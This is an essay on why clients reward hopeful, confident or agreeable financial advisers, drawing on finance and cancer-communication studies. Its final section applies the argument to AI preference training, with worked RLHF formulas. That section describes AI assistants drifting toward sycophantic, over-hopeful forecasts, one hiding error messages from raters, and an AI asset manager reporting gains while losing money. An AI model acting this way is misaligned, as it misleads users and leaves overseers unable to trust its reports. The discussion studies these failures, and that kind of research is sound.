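Investors may also wrongly assume that hard work must produce better results. It does in most of life, and an index fund seems to involve no work. Heaton and Pennington (2018), in *How Active Management Survives*, tested this with two short internet surveys of Americans over 30 with household incomes above $100,000. They asked 1,004 people which was more likely: that "ABC Fund" would earn a good return this year, or that it would earn a good return and also employed analysts who worked hard to find the best stocks. The second option was chosen by 62.8%, although it can't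 be more likely because it adds a condition to the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

A separate group of 1,001 people saw a more detailed version, in which the fund's founder had been a successful trader at Goldman Sachs and the fund employed Harvard-trained physicists and economists and statisticians with doctorates. Heaton and Pennington had added the detail to make the combination look obviously unlikely, but 31% of respondents made the mistake, as did 28% of those who said they knew something about the stock market.

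The surveys show that many well-off adults make a logical error about funds, but they are weaker evidence that belief in hard work causes it. In the first group, 65% of people who strongly endorsed the work ethic made the error, compared with 59.4% of the rest. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the difference in the second group about 9% of the time. People also make this error about subjects unrelated to effort. In an earlier test by Tversky and Kahneman, 58% thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. A version of the survey that added an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the fund's offices, would have helped to show whether effort in particular mattered.

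Some respondents may also have taken the question to mean "which fund would you expect to do better, an ordinary one or one with hard-working analysts?" Choosing the second would then not be a logical error, though they may still be wrong about funds. The surveys didn't mention index funds or fees, and respondents didn't have to invest any money.

Heaton and Pennington see their results as evidence against pleasure as a motive. They argue that people buy cigarettes and soft drinks because they enjoy them but invest to have more money later, and their respondents seemed to think that active funds perform better. But an investor in Brunnermeier and Parker's model would also think that active funds perform better. A survey of what people believe can't show whether they believe it because the evidence misled them or because the belief is pleasant.

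### Telling the audience what it already believes

One theory of biased news is useful here, because an adviser, like a newspaper, has an audience that can go elsewhere. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. When readers share a belief, competition between newspapers lowers prices but doesn't make the news more accurate, because all the newspapers slant towards that belief. When readers disagree, as they do about politics, newspapers split the audience between them and slant towards the extremes, though someone who read every newspaper could still form a balanced view.

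Such a taste could slant forecasts even if a client cares more about accuracy than agreement. Suppose his annoyance grows with the square of a forecast's distance from the evidence, and with the square of its distance from his own belief, but he gives the first three times as much weight. The forecast he likes best is then a quarter of the way from the evidence to his belief. If the evidence gives a fund a 13% chance of beating its index and he believes the chance is 50%, his favourite forecast is about 22%, and he will choose an adviser who gives it over one who says 13%.

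This client wants agreement, and he gets a hopeful forecast only because he was already hopeful. A client who thought the fund was doomed would want a forecast below 13%. Advisers to fund investors would therefore tend to give hopeful forecasts only if most of their clients were hopeful, which seems likely of people about to buy.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) reach a similar result without assuming that anyone enjoys having their beliefs confirmed. In their model, readers want accuracy but can't check it directly, so they judge a source partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. Newspapers then slant their reports towards readers' beliefs to appear competent, which can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

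Suppose a client is 80% sure that a fund will beat the market. She thinks her adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who always knows the outcome, or a guesser, who tosses a coin. To her, there is an 80% chance that an expert would predict success and a 50% chance that a guesser would. If the adviser predicts success, her estimate of the chance that he is an expert rises from 50% to 62%. If he predicts failure, it drops to 29%. An expert who knows the fund will fail therefore seems more likely to be an expert if he falsely predicts success.

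Later evidence can reverse this. If the client sees the fund fail, an adviser who predicted the failure rises to 67% in her estimate, and one who predicted success falls to zero. As long as the client takes forecasts at face value, honesty is better for the expert's reputation when the chance that she will learn the outcome and hold him to it is more than about one in three. A client who suspected slant would discount a cheerful forecast, making lying less useful.

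Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias when the audience gets independent evidence of the truth. In a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006), the prediction is that there will be more bias where outcomes take a long time to emerge. Weather forecasters learn the outcome the next day, and Brunnermeier and Parker mention them as a profession whose predictions are very accurate. A client given a ten-year forecast for a fund may have changed adviser by the time the outcome is known.

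Gentzkow and Shapiro report evidence consistent with their predictions, but it comes from news. Investors are in some ways better placed than newspaper readers to judge accuracy, because funds publish their returns and clients can look up how an adviser's earlier choices did. If clients wanted accuracy above all, these records should restrain advisers more than they seem to. Perhaps clients don't check the records, or they also like agreement, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assume. The two theories also differ on competition, which in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model can reduce bias if the outlets have separate owners. Showing clients how past forecasts turned out should help a lot if they are trying to find a competent adviser, but much less if they simply enjoy being agreed with.

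### Money that follows skill

In all the explanations so far, investors earn less than they could because of error, anxiety or a taste for something other than returns. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that rational investors would produce much the same pattern. In their model, some managers can beat the market, but only with a limited amount of money. A manager with a few good ideas can easily invest $50 million in them, but with $5 billion he runs short of ideas and his own buying pushes up the prices he pays.

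Nobody knows at first which managers are skilled, so investors learn from returns. When a fund does well, they conclude that its manager is probably better than they had thought, and they send more money. They stop when the fund has grown so large that they expect it to do no better than an index fund of similar risk. In symbols, money flows until

expected skill = cost of size + fee

Suppose investors expect a manager to beat the market by 4 percentage points a year before costs. The fee is 1 point, and every $100 million in the fund adds another point of costs. At $100 million, investors can expect to beat the market by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 points, so they add more money. At $300 million, they can expect 4 − 1 − 3 = 0, so they stop adding money. The manager then collects $3 million a year in fees.

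The fund then beats the market by 12 points in its first year. Much of that was probably luck, so with the values Berk and Green use, investors raise their estimate of the manager's skill by only about a twelfth of the surprise, from 4 points to 5. The fund grows to $400 million, where 5 − 4 − 1 = 0. The manager's income rises to $4 million, while investors can still expect only an index fund's return. If the same surprise came in the fund's tenth year, investors would weigh it against a longer record and raise their estimate by only about 0.6 points, and the fund would grow to about $360 million.

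So investors can chase past returns, and the good returns can fade, without anyone having made a mistake. In *Five Myths of Active Portfolio Management*, a plain-language account, Berk says that investors "are chasing future performance" and compete away the benefit in the process. The managers keep the gains because skill is scarce and investors' money is plentiful.

Berk and Green set the two values that describe skill in their model by eye, so that its funds survived and attracted money at about the same rates as real ones. With those values, about 80% of managers could earn more than a 1.5% fee on the first dollar they invested. This doesn't contradict Fama and French's lower estimates of skill, which describe funds at their actual size, after growth has used up much of the advantage. But because the values were chosen to match the data, the match is only weak evidence that the model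 is right. Investors who naively extrapolated from past returns would also move money into last year's winners.

The evidence that size hurts performance is better. Harvey and Liu studied US share funds from 1991 to 2011 and found that when an average fund doubled its size relative to the industry, its alpha fell by 0.2 percentage points a year, according to Institutional Investor's *How greedy asset gathering undermines performance*. Berk and Green's theory predicts a decline, but this one is so small that a manager with a large advantage would have to attract enormous sums before the advantage disappeared.

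The main problem is that investors in the model should match index funds after fees, but real investors fall short by roughly 0.65 to 1 percentage points a year. Gennaioli and colleagues add that many people pay brokers large fees to help them choose these funds, and that expensive funds tend to do worse even before fees, the opposite of what the model implies. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) finds errors in how the model handles changes in a fund's size caused by its own investment returns, and proposes a different model.

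Slow learning might explain part of the shortfall. Pastor and Stambaugh suggest that investors are unsure how quickly returns fall as the whole active industry grows, and that they get few chances to find out because the industry's size changes little from year to year. Investors who expect returns to improve if the industry shrinks somewhat would then withdraw only a moderate amount of money after a long run of disappointing returns.

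The fees that large institutions pay may need less explanation. Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse (2016), in *Asset Managers*, found that actively managed institutional accounts beat their benchmarks by 0.42 percentage points a year after fees between 2000 and 2012. They attribute this to factor exposures: the accounts held more of certain broad types of investment that did well. Institutions might have been able to buy the same exposures for less, but they had not obviously wasted their money on active management.

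An investor can also accept that the average active fund trails the market and still buy one because she thinks she can find the better managers. Foster and Warren (2015), in *Why Might Investors Choose Active Management?*, calculated what fee such an investor should be willing to pay. Their investor holds several active funds and replaces a manager when she loses confidence in him or when too much new money dilutes his returns. With realistic inputs, some investors could justify the fees they paid, especially institutions, which can usually negotiate lower ones. Some individuals paid fees at which Foster and Warren could explain the choice of active funds only by allowing for psychological biases. They also calculated that investors who were too optimistic about their ability to choose managers could lose significant amounts.

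Most investors can't be better than average at choosing managers, and professional help doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Interviews with Institutional Investors* (Foster and Warren, 2016), professionals explaining how they chose managers stressed their judgement of the people involved more than past performance. Investment consultants choose in a similar way, and research by Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, as described by the Australian investment publication Firstlinks, found no evidence that the funds consultants recommended did better than the others. A buyer who trusts her own judgement of people may therefore be overrating it, and a manager who makes a good impression would benefit even if he never made a hopeful forecast.

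### Where hope is necessary

"Selling hope" describes only some of these explanations well. The last column of the table gives an investor's expected response, under each explanation, to an accurate forecast, such as a 13% chance that a fund will beat its index over ten years.

| Explanation | Does it need a taste for hope? | Likely response to an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in expectation (Brunnermeier and Parker) | Yes, though investors may not know they have it | Dislikes the forecast and may find reasons to ignore it |
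| Reassurance (Gennaioli and colleagues) | No. It needs trust, and managers pander only if clients also have mistaken beliefs | Keeps the adviser, but may accept a different fund |
| Extrapolation, or belief in effort (Heaton and Pennington) | No, only error | Stops buying, if the forecast is convincing |
| Liking for agreement (Mullainathan and Shleifer) | No. It needs a taste for confirmation, which favours hope only among hopeful clients | Prefers an adviser who agrees with her |
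| Judging advisers by plausibility (Gentzkow and Shapiro) | No, only uncertainty about who is competent | Doubts the adviser at first, and trusts him more if the fund then lags |
| Money following skill (Berk and Green) | No, only rational search | Is surprised, having expected the fund to match an index fund on average |
| Confidence in picking managers (Foster and Warren) | No. It needs real ability or an inflated view of one's own | Accepts the figure for the average fund and expects to choose a better one |

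## Experiments and audits on which human advisers clients reward

Experiments can test whether clients reward an adviser for being hopeful, certain, agreeable or good at telling a story, because a researcher can change one of these traits and keep the rest of the advice the same. It also matters whether the reward measured is rating an adviser highly, hiring him or following his advice, because a client who does one doesn't always do the others.

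### Agreement

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained visitors pose as ordinary clients of financial advisers. Some visitors brought portfolios that chased recent returns, which is profitable for advisers. Others held a lot of shares in one company, or index funds with very low fees, which are less profitable for advisers. The advisers encouraged visitors to chase returns. They also pushed active funds with higher fees, even when a visitor already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

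An adviser who mainly wanted to agree with clients would have praised the index funds too. Financial interests therefore explain the advisers' behaviour better than sycophancy does. The audit also shows only what advisers offered, not what real clients reward, because the visitors were posing as clients.

Schoar and Sun (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, studied the clients instead. Their results cover 521 people from the Boston area who came to laboratories at MIT and Harvard in 2012. Participants first ranked the importance of seven parts of an investment strategy, such as diversification, low fees and picking good stocks. The rankings showed whether they leaned towards active or passive investing. Each participant then watched a four-to-six-minute video in which an actor playing a financial adviser recommended either active or passive investing. Schoar and Sun chose the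 video at random, so many people heard advice that contradicted their views.

Participants rated their agreement with the advice from 1 to 9, and ratings were 0.64 points lower when the advice contradicted their earlier view. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who heard welcome advice would give a higher rating than someone who heard unwelcome advice about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. That preference is modest, but it would matter to anyone who adjusted their advice in response to thousands of ratings. A question about agreement was bound to produce some such difference, but Schoar and Sun got similar results when they asked whether the advice was convincing.

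Some of the penalty probably reflected good judgement. The lowest ratings came from people who favoured passive investing and heard advice to invest actively, especially those who had done well on a test of financial knowledge. People who had done badly on the test rated all the advice about the same.

Unwelcome advice still changed people's beliefs. Schoar and Sun scored beliefs from −4 (strongly in favour of active investing) to +4 (strongly in favour of passive). Among less knowledgeable people, the video advocating passive investing moved those who had favoured active investing by an average of 3.3 points, and the video advocating active investing moved those who had favoured passive by 2.3 points. Among more knowledgeable people, the corresponding shifts were 2.8 and 0.85 points. An adviser who looked only at his ratings might conclude that contradicting clients had failed, even though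 many of them had moved towards his view.

Participants also chose a portfolio, knowing that they might win $3,000 invested in it. Among those who had favoured active investing, the passive video raised the share choosing an index fund by about 58 percentage points compared with the active video. Among those who had favoured passive investing, the active video raised the share choosing an active fund by 47 points. But Schoar and Sun matched each active fund with an index fund of about the same risk and return after fees, so following the advice cost participants almost nothing. Some may have followed it only because they had heard it minutes earlier.

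Advisers earn money when clients come back. People who already favoured passive investing rated the passive advice highly, but weren't more willing to return to that adviser with their own money. Schoar and Sun infer that recommending passive funds is unlikely to be profitable for advisers. One possible reason is that a client who is happy with index funds doesn't need much further advice.

Participants also responded to how the advisers were paid. Some actors said they received a flat fee, and others said they earned commission on sales. Participants rated the flat-fee advisers' advice about 0.55 points higher, a difference nearly as large as the one for agreement, and moved their beliefs 0.77 points further towards it.

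In another experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found that first impressions of an adviser tend to last. Almost two thirds of their participants made choices consistent with using unclear advice to confirm what they already believed. If agreeing with a new client creates a good first impression, the adviser may keep benefiting from it after his advice gets worse.

### Certainty

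Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the research, the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about equally often. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. Students tended to think he knew more, and in one experiment his confidence also affected how often they thought he had been right.

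Suppose both advisers correctly predict the direction of 16 of the 24 stocks. If one always says he is 67% sure and the other always says 95%, their Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.30, and the lower score is better. A client who counted correct calls would rate the advisers equally, and a client who took confidence as a sign of knowledge would choose the one with the worse forecasts.

Competition may encourage overconfidence. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers sold advice, competing for customers in one and each having a single customer in another. Advisers were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had to compete. This is evidence against the view that competition makes advisers more accurate, at least when customers can't easily tell who is right.

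These results don't show exactly what clients like about confident advisers. A client may dislike an adviser who seems unsure of himself without disliking advice that admits uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In many of them, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games after receiving advice based on betting markets. One adviser might say that the Chicago Cubs would win, and another that they had a 57% chance of winning. Some advisers began by saying that they weren't sure.

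Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they weren't sure, but they rated a forecast that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning higher than a flat prediction that they would win. Unlike the percentage, the word "probably" lowered ratings, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). More than 80% of participants chose an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who gave flat predictions, whichever order the two appeared in, according to figures quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post about the research.

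These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies offered different choices. Most of Price and Stone's students preferred the more extreme of two sets of probabilities, while most of Gaertig and Simmons's participants preferred a probability to a definite prediction. In a laboratory study, Gaertig and Simmons also found that people liked uncertain advice more when the probability was larger. An adviser may therefore gain nothing by declaring that a fund will beat its index, but gain something by saying 80% when the evidence supports only 60%. He would still be overconfident, but he would sound open about the uncertainty.

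Baseball games are obviously uncertain, so people may have found unqualified predictions about them foolish. Clients may be less aware that an investment manager's success is uncertain too. But the preference doesn't seem limited to one way of expressing doubt. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that people generally followed a numerical estimate at least as often when the adviser added a range around it.

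Clients also differ in how they judge confident advisers. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. By contrast, in one of Price and Stone's earlier experiments, students who enjoyed thinking hard seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly. The findings could differ because enjoying hard thinking may not be the same as questioning a first impression.

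### What happens when clients can check

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens to confident advisers when clients find out that the advice was wrong. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and could win prizes for accuracy. After each guess, they received an estimate from an adviser who, they were told, had seen the whole body, and they could then revise their guess. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure that the weight fell within a ten-pound range, and unsure advisers about 30%. Accurate advisers were always right while participants were judging them, and inaccurate ones always missed by two to four ranges.

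The first experiment had 184 participants and the second had 377, mostly students. The table shows how credible participants found each type of adviser when they learned after every photograph whether the adviser had been right.

| Adviser | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Accurate and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
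| Inaccurate and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Inaccurate and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy mattered most. Confidence clearly hurt inaccurate advisers and helped accurate ones a little, though in the second experiment that benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

Some participants in the second experiment never learned whether their adviser was right. They rated confident advisers at 3.54 and unsure ones at 3.20, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference to the ratings. Confidence had a larger effect on participants' final estimates. They moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's estimate, compared with 60% for an unsure one. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds and heard an estimate of 180 would typically have ended up at about 178 with a confident adviser and 168 with an unsure one.

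A third group could pay to find out whether the adviser was right. This cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and a good guess could earn at most two. Of the people with a confident adviser, 35% paid at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Out of five chances to check, people with a confident adviser paid 0.63 times on average, and people with an unsure one paid 1.58 times. The adviser's accuracy didn't affect how often people paid. A confident adviser therefore has a second advantage, because clients are less likely to discover his mistakes.

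These results broadly match what Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of reputation would predict, since inaccurate advisers benefited from confidence only when the truth was not revealed. Judging a forecast would also be harder for a fund's clients than for Sah and colleagues' participants, who saw an inaccurate adviser be wrong five times in a row.

### Stories

There is good evidence that stories change investors' beliefs, but much less evidence that investors prefer advisers who tell stories. In Barron and Fries's experiment, described earlier, investors found invented accounts more persuasive when they fitted the company's results better. But the investors weren't choosing whom to hire, so the experiment doesn't show whether a storyteller would win more clients than an adviser who just gave the figures.

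Schoar and Sun wrote their video scripts with working financial advisers, so the videos were closer to what a real client hears than the dates and probabilities in Barron and Fries's experiment. Both videos said that active funds usually charge more. The passive video warned that high fees reduce returns over long periods and said that index funds do better on average. The active video said that better management justifies the fees and that many of the best-performing funds are active. The facts in both videos can be true at once, so an adviser could lead clients to either conclusion without telling them anything false about past returns.

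Schoar and Sun didn't include a video that gave the facts without a recommendation, so their results can't show how much of the change in beliefs came from the story and how much from the facts each video emphasised.

### Optimism

The most direct evidence from finance that optimism is rewarded comes from stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage firms. In a 2003 study, Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 firms between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among analysts of similar accuracy, so were those whose forecasts were higher than other analysts'. Optimism mattered more and accuracy less when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell, and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

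These rewards came from employers. A brokerage firm earns fees from companies that issue shares and commissions from investors who trade them, so it can profit from good news whether or not investors like hearing it. Hong and Kubik also measured optimism relative to other analysts, so an analyst they counted as optimistic may still have been too pessimistic about the actual outcome. The study is therefore strong evidence that a profession can reward favourable forecasts, but weaker evidence that investors want them.

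*When leaders disclose uncertainty* describes earlier research in which participants advised people to make overly optimistic predictions instead of accurate or pessimistic ones. The participants may have thought optimism would help those people succeed. A client choosing a fund has less reason to think this way, because her optimism can't make the fund perform better.

Medicine provides a better test of whether listeners reward optimism. *Communication of Bad News to Patients* describes a randomised trial with 100 patients at a supportive cancer care clinic. They watched two videos of a doctor giving bad news to someone with advanced cancer, one more optimistic than the other. The actors playing the doctors kept the same posture and made the same number of empathetic statements. Patients rated the doctors' compassion from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), giving the more optimistic doctor 15 and the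 other 23. Fifty-seven patients preferred the more optimistic doctor.

The two doctors behaved so similarly otherwise that optimism probably caused most of the difference. But a doctor can sound optimistic without overstating the chance of recovery, for example by talking about what treatment might still achieve. So the patients may have been rewarding a kinder way of giving the same forecast.

In a larger study, published in 2012, Weeks and colleagues looked at what 1,193 US patients believed about the chemotherapy they were receiving for lung or bowel cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can extend life and relieve symptoms at this stage, but it is very unlikely to cure the disease. About 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer didn't seem to understand this. The odds of being mistaken were 1.9 times as high among the third of patients who rated their doctor's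 communication best as among the third who rated it worst. For example, if two thirds of the patients in the lowest group were mistaken, about 79% of those in the highest group would be.

The correlation that Weeks and colleagues found doesn't prove that patients reward doctors for false hope, because the survey didn't record what the doctors said. The obvious explanation is that some doctors avoided the truth and their patients liked them for it. But patients with a hopeful temperament might expect a cure and also rate their doctor highly, whatever he told them. Others might have heard an honest forecast from a doctor they liked and been unable to accept it. The results would look much the same in each case.

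Other research suggests that false hope and satisfaction don't always go together. In *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*, more than 80% of patients whose chemotherapy was not intended to cure them thought that it might, and patients overall were very satisfied with their doctors' communication. But those with incurable disease were more likely than the others to say that doctors hadn't explained everything clearly.

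Many patients want their doctors to offer hope without exaggerating. *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients* reports that 61.8% of patients wanted their oncologist to find a way to maintain hope when discussing the future, but only 16.9% said that keeping hope was more important than hearing the truth.

### Advisers who believe their own advice

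An adviser can recommend a poor investment without meaning to deceive. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared the personal investments of a large group of Canadian financial advisers with those of their clients. Like their clients, the advisers traded often, chased past returns and preferred expensive active funds. After fees, the advisers earned about 3% a year less than the market's returns and the risk they took would have predicted, and their clients did about as badly.

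Most of the advisers probably believed in what they were selling. They kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, which suggests they hadn't held these funds only to reassure clients that the advice was sincere.

One possible reason is that people who believe in active management are more likely to become advisers. Someone who thinks investing means buying a few index funds and leaving them alone may see little point in a career recommending funds. Clients and employers could then strengthen the tendency, without making any adviser dishonest, by hiring, promoting and returning to those who already believed in active management. The Canadian study doesn't show how much of this selection takes place.

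Requiring sincere advisers to say what they think would not correct their mistakes. Paying them a flat fee would not either, although Schoar and Sun's participants trusted flat-fee advice more. The client would need a way to compare the adviser's forecasts with what happened.

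## How training on approval could produce hopeful forecasts, and how to test it

Preference training selects among an assistant's possible replies, much as clients and employers may select among advisers. A standard formula gives how much more probable the training makes the replies that raters like.

### From choices to probabilities

Developers first have to turn raters' choices into scores. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write for a request x and two replies, y₁ and y₂, as

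P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here r(x, y) is the reward, a number that represents how much raters like reply y to request x, and exp is the exponential function. The probability that raters prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If raters pick a hopeful reply over a calibrated one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the hopeful reply's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.405.

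Training then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from where it started. To calculate it, take each reply's new probability divided by its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the replies the new model gives. The number β sets the price of drift. The best possible solution is

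π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y to request x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. Z(x) is the sum of π₀ × exp(r/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). DPO, which trains directly on pairs of replies, aims for the same solution.

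Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For a forecast, the reward is evidence of which reply people like, and it contains information about the future only to the extent that raters have any.

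### A worked example

Suppose a starting model answers a question about a fund in only two ways. It gives a calibrated reply 80% of the time, saying the fund has a 13% chance of beating its index, and a hopeful reply 20% of the time, putting the chance at 50%. The odds of the hopeful reply are therefore 1 to 4, or 0.25. If raters prefer the hopeful reply 60% of the time, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

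With β = 1, the odds become 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the hopeful share rises to 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, so the odds become 14.4 and the share rises to about 94%. The table gives the hopeful share after training for other levels of rater preference.

| How often raters pick the hopeful reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 10% | 0.4% |
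| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

Raising the share of hopeful forecasts from 20% to 94% increases the average reward by 0.30 and adds 1.28 of drift. At β = 1 the penalty for that drift far exceeds the added reward, but at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.13. The average forecast a user hears rises from about 20% in the starting model to 23% at β = 1 and 48% at β = 0.1. A modest preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to give hopeful forecasts almost every time, even though 40% of the raters' choices went the other way. When raters are evenly split, the multiplier is 1 and the share of hopeful forecasts stays the same.

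Real models can write many hopeful and many calibrated replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a result that covers this case. They applied it to agreement with users' false beliefs, but it holds for any trait a reply either has or lacks:

change in share = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z

Here p is the share of replies with the trait before training. M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among replies with the trait, and M₀ is the same average among the others. (Their β is one divided by the β used here.) In the example with β = 1, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.5 − 1)/1.1, or about 7 percentage points, as before.

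Training changes little when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of reply, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. If the model gave the hopeful reply 1% of the time before training, training with the same raters and β = 1 would raise that to only 1.5%.

M₁ and M₀ can also differ in a way that average rewards don't show. Suppose every calibrated reply has a reward of 0. Of the hopeful replies, 90% have a reward of −0.3, and the other 10%, which are unusually well written, have a reward of 1. Hopeful replies then have a lower average reward, and with β = 1 their share falls from 20% to 19%. With β = 0.1 it rises above 99%, because training strongly favours the few hopeful replies with a reward of 1. An audit that compared only average rewards would wrongly predict a fall in that case.

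### Why real training departs from the formula

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong: the target may be wrong, or the model may fail to reach it.

The target depends on a reward model, which developers estimate from a limited number of raters' choices. Raters often disagree, and Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single score, so it can't distinguish raters who all slightly favour hope from raters split between enthusiasts and sceptics. Lambert writes that when training relies too heavily on such a score, the score keeps rising while the replies get worse, and the model can become wordy, rigid or sycophantic.

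The target is also hard to reach. The formula assumes developers can adjust the replies to each request separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every request. Training it to be encouraging about people's essays might therefore change its forecasts about their investments. A small β makes the target even harder to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses rewards that are either 1 or 0, predicts that a model unable to match the ideal solution will concentrate on a few high-scoring replies. The hopeful share might then be nearly 100% or nearly zero, depending on which replies those are.

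Developers don't always keep the penalty fixed, either. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that some recipes for training models to reason drop it. Its own recipe keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the starting model in the formula with a more recent version of the model in training. If developers did this while training on approval, the shift toward hopeful forecasts would compound. With β = 1 and the raters from the example, the hopeful share would rise from 20% to 27% after one round, 36% after two and 46% after three. After ten rounds it would reach 94%, the same as after a single round with β = 0.1.

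Because of these complications, the formula predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size. Shapira and colleagues checked the formula by generating several replies to each prompt and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. Agreement with users' mistakes rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction.

### From clients to raters

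In the finance case, clients decide which advisers and funds receive money, and the returns that would show who was right come slowly and depend heavily on luck. In training, raters play a similar role, because their ratings influence which replies the model becomes more likely to give. Raters usually have no outcomes at all to judge by.

Training on approval can favour hopeful forecasts even if raters don't enjoy hope. Suppose the fund with a 13% chance of beating its index would leave a buyer $2,000 ahead of an index fund if it succeeded and $1,000 behind if it failed. On average the buyer would lose 0.87 × $1,000 − 0.13 × $2,000 = $610. But someone who believes a 50% forecast expects to gain $500, so she buys the fund. Someone who believes the 13% forecast stays with the index fund and gains nothing. If each rates the advice by how much she expects to benefit, the hopeful forecast gets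 the higher rating.

Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two values. The foresight value of a reply is the benefit a person expects after reading it, so changing her expectations can raise the reply's rating. The hindsight value uses an outcome prediction that the reply can't influence. In the example, the hopeful reply has a foresight value of $500 and a hindsight value of −$610. The gap would be smaller if a rater saw both replies side by side, because the conflicting forecasts would give her a reason to doubt both.

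*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees a clean log may assume that all went well, so training favours hiding the errors unless the rater is suspicious enough of clean logs. Lang and colleagues proved that if training on such ratings leads away from the best behaviour, the assistant will make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both. An adviser who pads a forecast with pages of analysis to look competent may be sacrificing performance in this way.

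The proof by Lang and colleagues assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened. They mention an AI asset manager that assures its owner of gains while losing money, but they leave such cases out of their analysis because the assistant supplies the rater's information. A rater judging a forecast is in much the same position, so the theorem supports the comparison with finance but does not strictly cover it.

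### Where the comparison fails

Raters often have no stake in the answer, especially if they are paid workers or AI models. They might still choose the hopeful reply because it seems kinder, and Shapira and colleagues suggest this as one reason raters like agreement. Another is that raters favour replies that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies, though Shapira and colleagues only conjecture this. On that view, a user who clicks thumbs up on advice about his own shares is more like a fund investor than a paid rater is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds the rater's state while judging as a separate source of bias that a reward model could learn.

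Raters also reward accuracy, and training amplifies that preference too. Suppose a third of raters know how rarely active funds beat their indexes and always choose the calibrated reply, while the rest choose the hopeful one 60% of the time. Raters as a whole then choose the hopeful reply 40% of the time, and training with β = 0.1 almost eliminates such replies. A well-informed minority of raters can therefore protect all users. This rarely happens in the fund market, where one investor's good judgement doesn't stop another from buying an expensive fund.

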